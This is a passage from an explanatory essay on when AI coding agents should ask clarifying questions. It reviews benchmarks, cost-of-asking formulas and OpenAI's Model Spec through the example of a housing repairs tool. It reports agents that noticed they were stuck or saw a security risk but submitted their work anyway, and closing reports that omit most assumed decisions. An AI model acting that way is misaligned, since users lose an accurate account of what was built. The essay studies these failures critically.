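Human experts then made three to five gaps in each task by removing facts, making them ambiguous or adding contradictions. One database question was about "quick pit stops" in motor racing, with no cutoff for "quick". Another was about "overcrowded" schools, a term the database didn't define. The researchers kept a task only if models almost always failed it with the gaps and at least one model usually passed it with the facts restored.

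The agent could ask a question at any time through a tool called ask_human. An older model, Llama 3.3 70B, compared each question with the list of gaps. If the question matched a gap, the agent got the missing fact. Otherwise, it got the reply "irrelevant question". Very broad questions counted as irrelevant, and a question that covered two gaps could fill only one.

When given all the facts and three attempts at each task, the four models in the main experiment passed 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 67% to 85% of the programming tasks. When the tasks had gaps and the models could use the ask tool, the best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 39.3% of the database tasks and 9.4% of the programming tasks. It found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks and 35% in the programming tasks. GPT-5.4 found fewer than 30% in either set.

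Later models have done better on the programming tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of them, compared with 1% for GPT-5.4, though it still found only a little over half of the gaps.

Trinh and colleagues also wanted to penalise agents that ask about everything. They combined precision $P$, the share of questions that hit a gap, with recall $R$, the share of gaps that the agent asked about:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

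An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, which gives a score of 14.5%. The formula treats all gaps alike, so failing to ask about gas would lower an agent's score no more than failing to ask how to count pit stops.

The GPT models rarely detected gaps, so they continued with wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes identified in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway, a failure that better detection alone wouldn't fix. Similarly, some agents in the security tests identified a risk and still delivered the insecure code.

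The *HiL-Bench* scores overstate how much harm guessing does in ordinary work. The experts excluded any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a standard value, such as three retries, so a guess in the benchmark is nearly always wrong.

The missing gas alert may also be harder to notice than these gaps, most of which are missing details in something the request already calls for. Counting the quick pit stops, for example, requires deciding what "quick" means. An assistant writing an alert would likewise find that it needs a phone number, but one building a plain queue would not, because the queue is complete without an alert.

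### Agents that ask only when told to

An earlier study, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), found that much depends on how strongly the instructions encourage questions. It tested models from 2024 and 2025, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama 3.1 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3 Coder. GPT-4o wrote vaguer versions of 500 detailed problem reports from real software projects, and a simulated user had the originals.

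When the instructions forced the models to ask questions, the answers helped every model, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports. Without an explicit prompt to ask, the models almost never did.

The researchers then gave agents a mix of full and vague reports and let them decide whether to ask questions. The table shows the results for three models under the mildest instruction, which said the agent could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest, which said asking was critical to success.

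| Model | Instruction | Asked nothing about a vague report | Asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Mild | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Strong | 18% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Mild | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Mild | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | Strong | 100% | 0% |

The strong instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 better at telling the two kinds of report apart. It made Llama ask about almost everything, and Qwen never asked. The vague versions also left out more code and error messages than real vague reports usually do, which should have made the gaps easy to see.

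All of these models are out of date, so the percentages are poor evidence about current assistants. The housing employee could still try a standing instruction such as "Before you build, ask me about anything that could put a tenant at risk." It is quick to write, though nobody seems to have measured whether it works for escalation requirements.

### When to ask

An agent often needs to look around before it knows what to ask. In one experiment by Trinh and colleagues, the share of gaps Claude Opus 4.6 found fell from 61% to 11% when it couldn't open the database, though it still had the database question and the tool for asking questions.

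Exploring the code first also saves the user from needless questions. In *Ambig-SWE*, the Claude Sonnet models usually did this and asked only about what they couldn't find there. Qwen 3 Coder asked about 50% more questions than Claude Sonnet 4 but gained only slightly more information.

It seems better to finish asking before writing code. *SWE-Clar* compared its usual procedure with one in which the agent could switch between coding and asking questions. When they could switch, Luna's pass rate fell from 49% to 26%, and Flash's from 39% to 13%. The researchers suggest that the agents mixed up old assumptions with newer answers, which fits their lower quiz scores. The comparison tested only the two cheapest models, and stronger ones may keep better track.

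For the housing tool, the assistant could read any repairs policy it has access to, then ask about the hotline and the rota in one message before it starts. Asking up front also suits an employee who wants to leave the assistant working for the afternoon. If a question about a gas leak comes up halfway through, the assistant should probably still ask the employee, even if that lowers the average pass rate.

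### Questions whose answers change the program

An assistant can think of dozens of questions about a repairs form, so it needs some way to pick. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, keep a question only if different answers would produce programs that behave differently. Their method, also called CONTRA, works in stages:

1. A model lists candidate questions over several rounds, and writes two plausible answers to each.
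2. It drops questions that don't concern what the program must do, and questions that the request already answers. To drop one as already answered, it has to cite the words that answer it.
3. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume answer A and three that assume answer B. It runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them.
4. It keeps the question if the two groups give different results on at least one input. A result counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group agree on it, so that one faulty program can't decide the matter.
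5. It asks the surviving questions one at a time, up to five, and uses each answer to decide whether the next question is still needed.

If $o_A(x)$ and $o_B(x)$ are the agreed results for input $x$ under the two answers, a question passes the fourth stage when

$$o_A(x) \neq o_B(x) \quad \text{for some } x.$$

For example, the question "Should gas reports go ahead of older repairs?" separates programs that sort purely by arrival from programs that put gas first. If a dripping tap is reported at nine and a smell of gas at ten, the two groups produce different queues, so the method keeps the question. It would drop a question about how to organise the code, because the answer would probably change nothing that a user could see.

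The fourth stage can also throw away good questions. If none of the inputs included a gas report, the two queues would look identical. When the researchers removed this stage for GPT-5-mini, the method found 38.9% of the key questions instead of 34.6%, but a smaller share of its questions were useful.

Fang and colleagues compared CONTRA with three simpler approaches on ClarifyCodeBench, a set of short programming problems that each come with a list of the key questions. With direct prompting, the model chooses whether to ask a question or write code. Ask-or-Assume adds a second agent that reviews this choice and can request a question instead of code. ClarifyGPT writes several programs from the same request and asks questions when the programs behave differently.

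The figures are averages over GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 419 incomplete problems and 80 complete ones.

| Method | Key questions missed | Questions that found nothing new on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 80.7% | 58.4% |
| Ask-or-Assume | 76.4% | 67.0% |
| ClarifyGPT | 71.7% | 83.4% |
| CONTRA | 62.0% | 54.6% |

CONTRA did best on both measures but still missed more than 60% of the key questions. Typically, two or three of every five questions it asked would be on the list, compared with about one in five for ClarifyGPT. A question that isn't on the list may still be good if whoever made the list didn't think of it.

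ClarifyGPT is particularly weak in cases like the gas report. If all of its trial programs sort repairs oldest first, they agree, and nothing prompts it to ask about the order. The more common an omission is, the less likely this method is to catch it. CONTRA starts from questions instead, so it can ask about a choice that every draft would have made, but only if the model includes emergencies when it lists candidate questions.

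Better questions led to only slightly better programs. GPT-5.5 solved 64.6% of the incomplete problems with CONTRA and 62.5% with direct prompting. The much larger gains in *SWE-Clar* are consistent with this, because they compare asking some questions with no contact at all. The small difference here suggests that a model fails for reasons other than the missing information, or can often guess what a short programming puzzle requires, though it is less likely to guess the right on-call number.

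### Training a model to ask

Researchers have also tried training models to ask better questions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) did this in *Asking What Matters* with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different outputs and a score, called the reward, steers it towards the better ones. They trained a small model to write questions about incomplete problem reports, while a separate agent did the coding. The reward was the average of four scores between 0 and 1:

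$$r = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(r_{\text{non-redundancy}} + r_{\text{diversity}} + r_{\text{answerability}} + r_{\text{relevance}}\right)$$

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the report doesn't already answer. Diversity falls when the model repeats itself or uses the same stock questions for every report. Answerability is the share of questions whose answers appear in the full version of the report. Relevance gives more weight to the kinds of information that best predicted success in earlier tests, above all error messages. A set of questions that does badly at one stage scores zero there and doesn't advance to the next, so the model can't make up for repetitive questions by asking relevant ones.

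The coding agent solved 36.8% of the problems when the trained model asked questions and 35.6% when GPT-5 did. The trained model asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 per report compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. Without any questions, the agent solved 22.4%, and with the full reports it solved 41.6%.

This reward could teach a model not to ask about gas. A question counts as answerable only if the full report contains the answer, and if the employee has never thought about emergencies, even a complete write-up of their idea wouldn't mention them. Adding the gas question to two answerable ones would lower the answerability score from 1 to two-thirds, although it might be the most important of the three. The relevance weights wouldn't suit a new tool either, because they come from reports of faults in existing software, and a repairs form that hasn't been built has no error messages to ask about.

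Rewarding answerable questions makes sense because users usually can't say what is going on inside a program, and an assistant that asks them wastes their time. But a question the user could never answer gets the same score as one the user hasn't considered yet. Researchers could improve the metric by asking real users afterwards whether they were glad the question came up.

Trinh and colleagues trained a model with a different reward. Each question that found a gap earned 0.3, each irrelevant or repeated question lost 0.1, and the model earned a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Even without that final reward, asking a question raises the expected score if it has more than a one in four chance of finding a gap. The training improved both the questions and the finished work, and a model trained only on database tasks also got better at asking about programming.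 This model too would lose points for asking about gas unless somebody had listed gas as a gap.

### What questions cost the user

The usual measure of friction is the number of questions. In the programming half of *HiL-Bench*, Claude Opus 4.6 asked 4.7 questions per task and GPT-5.3-Codex asked 1.5. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) measured the average number of conversation turns an agent took to get each missing fact it obtained. GPT5-Coder took 1.5 turns and Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. This average excludes facts the agent never obtained, so an agent could look efficient by getting one easy answer and giving up on the rest.

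A more telling measure is how often an agent asks questions unnecessarily. Fang and colleagues ran two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenHands, with the same model, Qwen3.8-27B. OpenHands asked at least one question on 32.5% of the complete problems, compared with 5% for Claude Code. On the incomplete problems, OpenHands identified only 8.4% of the key questions and Claude Code 6.3%. OpenHands would therefore have interrupted a user much more often for very little extra benefit.

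The number of questions can also understate the work needed to answer them. In *Asking What Matters*, GPT-5 Nano asked for the user's full build process, the exact commands and any custom scripts in a single "question". An employee could answer "Do you have an emergency hotline?" in a few seconds, but might need an hour to list every hazard and who deals with it.

Poor questions may also make the software worse. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues left answerability out of the reward, the success rate fell from 36.8% to 24.4%, barely above the rate with no questions. They attribute the drop to useless exchanges that ended up in the coding agent's instructions. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agent still solved 29.6% of the problems with GPT-5 Nano's questions, which were no more answerable.

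None of these experiments measured annoyance, because they all used simulated users, which don't get impatient or quit. *Ambig-SWE* acknowledges that its simulated user may be more cooperative than real ones. A housing employee who has answered four pointless questions may well reply "whatever you think" to the fifth, which could be the question about gas.

A coding assistant can interrupt users less by building first and asking for confirmation afterwards. Fang and colleagues made an add-on for Claude Code that reviews the finished work and lists the choices that the request left open. On 40 small tasks, it listed 262 decisions, 116 of which (44%) were missing from the agent's own account of its work.

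The add-on also made the reports clearer. A useful entry states what the request left open, what the agent chose and what else it could have chosen. Claude Code's entries included all three for 2 of the 70 decisions it reported without the add-on, and for 31 of 67 with it. The same model did much of the reviewing and the grading, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, 2 out of 70 is a poor result for anyone who relies on an assistant's closing message to learn what it assumed.

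In a demonstration, the agent took 40 seconds to write the code and the review took another 90. That is a short wait, but the user then has to read the list of decisions. Five decisions about a small change are manageable, while a whole repairs tool could involve dozens, and the user could easily skim past "reports appear oldest first".

### How to word the question about gas

"Do you need escalation?" is a weak question. The employee may not know what "escalation" means here, and "no" is the quickest way to get on with the job. A "yes" doesn't help much either, because the assistant still doesn't know whom the software should alert.

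The question "If a tenant reports gas at night, who should be alerted?" describes the problem and asks for a fact. The employee might name the on-call plumber, say that tenants ring the hotline, or admit that they don't know. The assistant would build something different in each case. Even "I don't know" is useful, because the employee then knows there is something to sort out before the form goes live.

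This wording, however, assumes that somebody should be alerted. An employee whose association already has a good hotline might name a colleague just to answer the question. Asking "What happens now if a tenant smells gas at night?" avoids this assumption. The employee may already know the answer, and doesn't have to design a procedure on the spot.

No study appears to have compared such wordings with real users. The closest evidence is in *Asking What Matters*, which analyzes questions that GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano wrote about 500 problem reports. The answerable questions more often asked for something the user could see, do or share. For example, "Which Python version?" was answerable, but "What is the optimal version?" was not. These two questions ask for different facts, so the comparison can't show the effect of wording alone. GPT-5 also decided which questions were answerable by checking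 the full report for an answer, so the analysis didn't test whether a person would understand them.

The *Ambig-SWE* experiments support this. Llama 3.1 asked general questions such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" and got little information from the answers. DeepSeek-V2 asked questions about the code that were so detailed that the user often couldn't answer them. The Claude models asked about behaviour and particular failures, which users could describe. A tenant smelling gas at night is one such failure, and the employee can picture it without knowing anything about software.

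Simulated users are a poor way to settle this, because their rules favour specific questions. The client in *SWE-Clar* must withhold details if a question is too broad, and the tool in *HiL-Bench* rejects very broad questions. A more basic problem is that a client with a complete list of requirements would know about the gas alert however the agent worded the question. Describing the tenant may help by reminding someone who has forgotten the alert, but this benefit can't be tested on simulated clients because they don't forget.

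A proper test would recruit people who order tools like this at work. The invitation couldn't mention emergencies, because that would prompt people to think about them beforehand. Each person would request a repairs form, and the assistant would ask one of the two questions, chosen at random. The researchers would then check whether the person had named someone to alert, confirmed that a hotline existed, or done neither. If 50% of the people asked the vague question and 70% of those asked the specific one ended up with a working arrangement, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance with a hundred people in each group.

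## How can the three options be weighed against each other?

One way to compare building only what was requested, adding the unstated requirement and asking about it is to estimate how much time each would take on average and how much harm its mistakes would do. Eric Horvitz (1999) used this method in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* to work out when a program should act on a guess about its user, ask, or do nothing.

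### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz worked at Microsoft on LookOut, a program that scanned the email a user was reading and could open the calendar to set up a meeting. LookOut used the wording of each message to estimate the probability that the user wanted to schedule something.

The user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The program weights the utilities by their probabilities and picks the option with the higher total. Suppose that, compared with the right choice, an unwanted action costs $a$ and a missed one costs $m$. Acting is then better when the probability that the user wants help is above

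$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+m}.$$

If an unwanted alert wastes 60 minutes of somebody's time and a missing one wastes 940, the program should act when the probability that the alert is wanted is above 6%. This threshold should be higher when the program would interrupt someone deep in other work, because the interruption does more harm, and lower when the user is in a rush and a failure to help does more harm.

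Asking usually annoys a user who doesn't want help less than acting would, but it delays a user who does. This produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants help. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the higher one.

The gas alert doesn't quite fit this pattern. LookOut could often read a meeting's date from the email itself, but a coding assistant may have to ask who should receive gas alerts even when it is certain that the employee wants them.

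Horvitz also recommends that an uncertain program do less, but do it correctly. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a meeting was on, it showed the user the whole week. Putting the gas helpline number on the repairs form is a similar compromise.

### What an answer is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is likely to be once the answer is known. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the idea to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents. If $V_{\text{now}}$ is the expected value of the best choice available now, and $V_{\text{after}}$ is the expected value of the best choice after an answer, averaged over the possible answers, the agent should ask when

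$$V_{\text{after}} - V_{\text{now}} > \text{cost of asking}.$$

Whether to ask depends on how serious a mistake would be, as well as on how unsure the assistant is. An assistant may have no idea what colour the employee would like for the heading, but a wrong guess takes seconds to fix. It may be fairly sure that the association has no emergency hotline, and the question can still be worth asking because a mistake could be so serious. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) makes the same prediction about people, that uncertainty should matter most when mistakes are serious. The CONTRA method drops a question if every answer leads to the same program. This can remove worthless questions, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be, so it treats the heading and the hotline alike.

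*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a model called an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The assistant begins with several guesses about the goal and revises them as the person speaks or acts. It gains nothing by following the request literally if the person wanted something else, so it has a reason to ask when the benefit of the answer outweighs the interruption.

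A method called REVOIR writes out possible goals, weighs each one by how well it fits the conversation, and simulates the user's answers to candidate questions. It asks a question only if asking looks better than acting immediately. In simulated household tasks, with some example users to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of a user's preferences. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

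REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct a bad answer afterwards, because an easy correction serves much the same purpose as a question. This makes sense only if the user can see the mistake, and a missing alert is easy to overlook. Like CONTRA, REVOIR can weigh only the possibilities it has generated.

### A cost for each option

Eight quantities are enough for a rough comparison of the three options for escalation logic. Effort is given in minutes, and all the values below are illustrative guesses. The office supplies tracker is a tool for ordering pens and paper, where hardly anything is urgent.

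| Symbol | Meaning | Housing tool | Office supplies tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | Chance that the user wants escalation logic | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| $q$ | Chance that nobody notices an omission before the tool is in use | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $O$ | Cost of an omission that nobody notices | 2,000 | 20 |
| $A$ | Cost of an addition that the user doesn't want | 60 | 60 |
| $w$ | Chance that a wanted addition has wrong details | 0.4 | 0.4 |
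| $W$ | Cost of those wrong details | 300 | 10 |
| $K$ | Cost of asking | 3 | 3 |
| $r$ | Chance that the answer fails to reveal the need | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A literal build costs something only if the user wants escalation logic and nobody notices in time that it is missing:

$$\text{literal build} = pqO$$

An unrequested addition can go wrong in two ways. The user may not want it, or may want it but with a different phone number or time limit:

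$$\text{unrequested addition} = (1-p)A + pwW$$

A question always costs the user's time. If the answer doesn't reveal the need, the assistant builds the plain queue, with the same risk as before:

$$\text{clarifying question} = K + prqO$$

The last formula is too favorable to asking because it assumes that the assistant gets every detail right after a useful answer, although agents in *SWE-Clar* sometimes broke rules they could explain correctly. The formula for a literal build is also too favorable, because it counts no loss from an omission that somebody spots before launch.

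### Three worked cases

The third case below uses the housing tool again, but the employee has gone home, so the assistant would have to wait eight hours for a reply. That raises $K$ from 3 to 480.

| Case | Literal build | Unrequested addition | Clarifying question | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing tool | 700 | 102 | 38 | Question |
| Office supplies tracker | 1 | 54.4 | 3.05 | Literal build |
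| Housing tool, user away overnight | 700 | 102 | 515 | Unrequested addition |

For the housing tool, asking the question takes three minutes and removes most of a 700-minute expected loss. An expected loss of 35 minutes remains because one answer in twenty doesn't reveal the need. Adding the alert without asking has an expected loss of 102 minutes, of which 84 come from wrong details and 18 from the chance that the user doesn't want an alert.

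Calculating the value of information gives the same result. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best choice is to add escalation, with an expected loss of 102 minutes. With an answer, the expected loss falls to 35 minutes, not counting the time spent on the question. The answer therefore saves an expected 67 minutes, and the assistant should ask if the question takes less time than that.

For the office supplies tracker, asking about escalation wastes the user's time, even if the question takes only three minutes. Building only what was requested is expected to lose the user one minute, so asking can save at most one minute on average. Adding escalation is much worse than asking, because the user will probably have to find and remove an alert they never wanted.

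The most fragile number in the housing case is $r$, because some answers, such as "whatever you think", don't reveal whether escalation is needed. If more than about 14% of answers are like this, adding escalation becomes a better option than asking, so the wording of the question could determine which option is best.

Wrong details after a useful answer matter less. If the assistant still got them wrong a tenth of the time, asking would take about 58 minutes instead of 38, well below the 102 minutes for adding the requirement.

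### When the user is away

The overnight result depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that all 480 minutes of waiting are lost. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) accounts separately for notifying a person, the time they spend answering, and the delay to the task. In its model, an agent can continue any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

Most of the repairs tool doesn't depend on the rota. The assistant can send its question and then build the form and the queue overnight, leaving only the alert to finish in the morning. If nobody needs the tool before then, the delay does almost no harm and $K$ falls back to a few minutes. The figure of 480 applies only if the assistant stops work until it gets a reply and the lost hours matter to someone.

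Wang and colleagues also found that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works. This is another reason to ask about the rota at the start.

The assistant can also search for the answer while it waits for a reply, and withdraw the question if it succeeds. Repeated searches soon stop being worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the association's files name an on-call contact, and that a search finds the name 60% of the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance drops to 17%, and after two to 8%, because each failure makes it more likely that the name isn't there at all. Wang and colleagues assume that whatever a search finds is correct, which is optimistic if the source is an old rota.

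The second assumption is that $W$, the time lost to wrong details, is only 300 minutes. That is reasonable if the alert reaches a colleague who has to forward it, but much too low if it goes to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. If $W$ is above about 1,775 minutes, asking loses less time than adding the alert, even with an eight-hour wait. So the case for adding an alert overnight applies only if the alert would still mostly work when the assistant's guesses are wrong.

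### Adding with a stated assumption

An assistant that adds an alert can also say so, and list what it guessed. Suppose the note takes one minute to read, and let $d$ be the chance that the user reads it and corrects any errors before tenants use the tool. The expected cost for the housing tool is then

$$102(1-d) + 1.$$

This is less than the 38 minutes for a question when $d$ is above about 0.64. Allowing five minutes for each correction raises the threshold to about 0.66.

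If 80% of users read the note and 80% of those fix whatever is wrong, $d$ is 0.64 and the two options are about equally good. The user also has to recognise the error, which is easy with a wrong name but harder with a time limit that nobody at the association has ever thought about.

A plain queue with a warning requires a far more attentive user than an added alert with a note, because the alert may still work if the user ignores the note, while a user who ignores the warning has no alert. Even without counting the work of adding an alert later, the plain queue's expected loss is $700(1-d)+1$, so it is better than asking only when $d$ is above about 0.95.

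When the employee can't be reached, the assistant can easily improve on a silent addition by stating its assumption in a note. If half of users read and correct the note, the time lost falls from 102 minutes to 52. The assistant can also make the note the first thing the employee sees in the morning, so that it works almost like a question.

### How often do users read the notes?

No study appears to have measured $d$, but research on how people supervise AI agents suggests that a high value is hard to achieve. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises several studies of how people read the record of an agent's work. In one, seventeen developers said they checked only parts of the record and relied on rules of thumb. In another, four software engineers paid less attention as a task went on and missed details of what the assistant had produced. A display designed to help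 people find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

That last result is a reason to worry about stated assumptions, because a clear list of guesses might make an employee who only skims it feel that they have checked the tool.

People can also accept an agent's changes without looking at them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that users who accepted changes automatically understood the finished code less well than those who reviewed each file. More careful people may be more likely to review, so reviewing may not explain the whole difference.

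Another problem is that most stated assumptions turn out to be fine. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) tested agents on an engineering design task. In one set of results, the accompanying notes mentioned an assumption for five of the six results that were wrong, but also for 19 of the 41 that were right. Only about one in five of the results with such a note was wrong. A reader who checks four notes and finds nothing may not check the fifth, just as an on-call worker stops answering alarms after too many false ones.

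These studies mostly concern professionals, who can look at the code instead of relying on the closing message. The housing employee can't, so they might read the message more carefully, or they might skip it and try the form.

Researchers will need a better method than watching screens to find out. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) recorded ten developers using a coding agent and warns that an open window doesn't prove that anyone is reading it. Planting an error and seeing who corrects it would be more informative. In an experiment on everyday decisions, *Is That Clear?* (2026) planted one mistake in each of two responses and none in a third. For the repairs tool, the note could name someone who left the association last year, and the researchers could count how many employees replaced the name before sending the link.

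Until someone does this, an assistant has little reason to assume that $d$ is above 0.64 for a note buried in a long message. A short note about one or two serious guesses is more likely to exceed that value. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which tested a display that listed an agent's assumptions, found that participants liked clarifying questions during a task. The paper predicts that asking about every decision would overburden them, and calls for research on which decisions justify an interruption and how to make people aware of the rest.

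### Harms that are hard to price

All these results depend on $O$, and nobody can say with confidence what it should be. Two thousand minutes is about 33 hours, which might cover an emergency visit, an inquiry and an apology, but not a death. Suppose a missed gas report has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a tenant who would otherwise have lived another 40 years, or about 21 million minutes. If a lost minute of life counts the same as a minute of effort, this risk adds 2,100 minutes to $O$, or 21,000 if the chance is 1 in 1,000.

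The choice between a literal build and a question doesn't depend on an accurate estimate of $O$, because asking takes less time overall whenever $O$ is above about 9 minutes. The choice between a question and an addition is more sensitive to $O$. If $O$ is 10,000 minutes and nothing else changes, the question takes 178 minutes overall and the addition still takes 102, because one answer in twenty doesn't reveal the need, and missing it now takes much more time.

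That comparison is misleading, though, because a higher $O$ means that a waiting tenant matters more, and a wrong phone number can leave the same tenant waiting. If $W$ also rises fivefold, to 1,500, the addition comes to 438 minutes and asking again has the lowest total, at 178 minutes. Unhelpful answers still account for 175 of those 178 minutes, which is a good reason to put the helpline notice on the form as well as asking.

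Another objection is that these harms shouldn't be added to the user's minutes. Horvitz counts only what is good for the user. Counting only that can't be right here, because it leaves out the person who smelled the gas. A missed gas report might then count only as one awkward email for the employee, say eight minutes, and the literal build would come out slightly ahead of asking, at 2.8 minutes against 3.14.

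Including the tenant's harm in the total avoids that mistake, but it also lets small time savings for many users offset a death. At 21 million minutes per death, sparing seven million users a three-minute question would balance one tenant's death. Many people would reject that trade, particularly since the tenant gets none of the saved time.

Alternatively, an assistant could first rule out any tool that might leave a gas report unseen all weekend without anyone at the association knowing, and then choose the remaining option with the fewest total minutes. This excludes a silent literal build, whatever the value of $O$, and an alert to an unread inbox. Someone still has to decide which harms are serious enough for such a limit. If it covered minor problems such as a late delivery of printer paper, the assistant would have to ask about emergencies whenever it built an office supplies tracker.

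### Misjudging whether the user wants it

The formulas are also only as accurate as the assistant's estimate of $p$. A common shortcut is to have the assistant ask whenever its uncertainty passes a fixed level, but recent experiments show that this can be unreliable.

In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had agents rate how incomplete each request was, from 0 to 1, and told them to ask for clarification if the rating reached a threshold. The tasks were simulated online shopping and household chores. He removed details, such as a product's colour or the object to move, from half of them. The table shows three of the five models he tested. The scores combine precision and recall the same way Ask-F1 does, and 1 is perfect.

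| Model and task | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, shopping | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1, household | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, shopping | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-exp, household | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| GLM-4.7, shopping | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| GLM-4.7, household | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.46 |

No threshold was best everywhere. For DeepSeek, 0.75 was the best setting for household tasks and by far the worst for shopping. GPT-5.1 asked for clarification on only about one in eight incomplete shopping requests, even at the lowest threshold. Newer models have replaced these, and each test had about 100 tasks, so small differences may be due to chance. Matsnev also found that the agents were overconfident about whether their actions would succeed, but this doesn't show that they generally underestimate how much information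 is missing from a request.

Another approach, similar to ClarifyGPT's, is to look for disagreement. Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026), in *CLAIM*, gave the same request to several models and grouped answers that meant the same thing. If a share $p_i$ of the answers falls in group $i$, the uncertainty is the entropy

$$E = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

and a score of at least 0.45 counts as a sign that the request needs clarification. If four of five models sorted the repairs queue oldest first and one put gas reports first, the entropy would be about 0.5, just enough for a question. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that models can agree while essential information is missing, so they have another model judge the request itself, and a further one settle any conflict. They use the results to train a single model to decide when to ask.

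A more basic flaw of a fixed threshold is that it ignores the stakes. With the illustrative figures, asking beats a literal build if $p$ is above about 32% for the office supplies tracker, but only about 0.3% for the housing tool. No single cut-off can suit both.

Dong and colleagues found the same difficulty in a guessing game that mixed animals with medical diagnoses, where a correct diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct animal. The best confidence threshold changed with the penalty for asking a question. Their value-of-information method did not require tuning a threshold, and with Gemini 2.5 Flash it beat every alternative at the three lowest penalties. At the two highest, it did worse than the best alternative, and at the very highest, asking nothing would have been better. The models' probabilities were also less accurate for diagnoses than for animals, so they may also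 be unreliable for judging whether mould is an emergency.

Moderate errors in $p$ would do little harm to the housing tool. Under the formulas, asking is better than adding an alert at any value of $p$, and better than a literal build unless $p$ is below 0.3%. An assistant that put the chance at 5% instead of 70% would still ask. Its estimate would have to be too low by a factor of more than 200 before building the plain queue without asking became the better choice.

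The assistant is more likely to fail by never considering emergencies, and so making no estimate. Extra thinking time may not prevent this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini, without their method, requested very few clarifications once its reasoning effort was set above "low". It seemed to use the extra effort to improve its answer to the question as written, without considering whether it needed more information.

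## What do AI developers tell their models to do?

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude are long public documents that describe how each company wants its models to behave. Their general rules about making assumptions, asking questions and overstepping settle part of how a model should handle the housing request and leave the rest to the model's judgement.

OpenAI published the current Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't address. OpenAI had already added rules for agents in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and the edition of 27 October 2025 covers them in detail. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the newest text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy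 and practice, so the 2025 wording is probably still a good guide, apart from a change to the rule on side effects.

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule one of five levels of authority: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the top two. "Developer" here means a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models. A user can override a user-level rule only by saying so explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. For example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

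### Assumptions and questions

The advice on stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions is a guideline, the weakest level. OpenAI tells the model to weigh the harm from a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, much as Horvitz did. The model should first look for the answer itself, in files or on the web. It should then usually attempt the task and tell the user what information would improve the result, unless a wrong assumption would do too much harm or the task is too unclear. Where possible, it should ask questions while it works.

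OpenAI's examples are low-stakes. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean Rochester, New York, and mention that other cities have the same name. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for their husband, the model should ask what they have in mind, because a generic card wouldn't be much use.

Under the part most useful for the housing request, the model can take actions that the request logically requires, as long as it tells the user what it is doing. It should get confirmation before taking actions that the request doesn't clearly imply.

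The assistant can therefore choose the queue's order and report it, but it should check with the employee before adding text messages. Someone could argue that any repairs tool for tenants does "clearly imply" some way of handling emergencies, so the assistant could build one without asking, but whether that is right depends on the hotline.

Because this is only a guideline, the employee can override it without meaning to. An employee who writes "I'm in meetings until five, just get it done" is telling the assistant not to stop for questions, but the assistant can still state its assumptions.

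### Why OpenAI wants agents to fill in details

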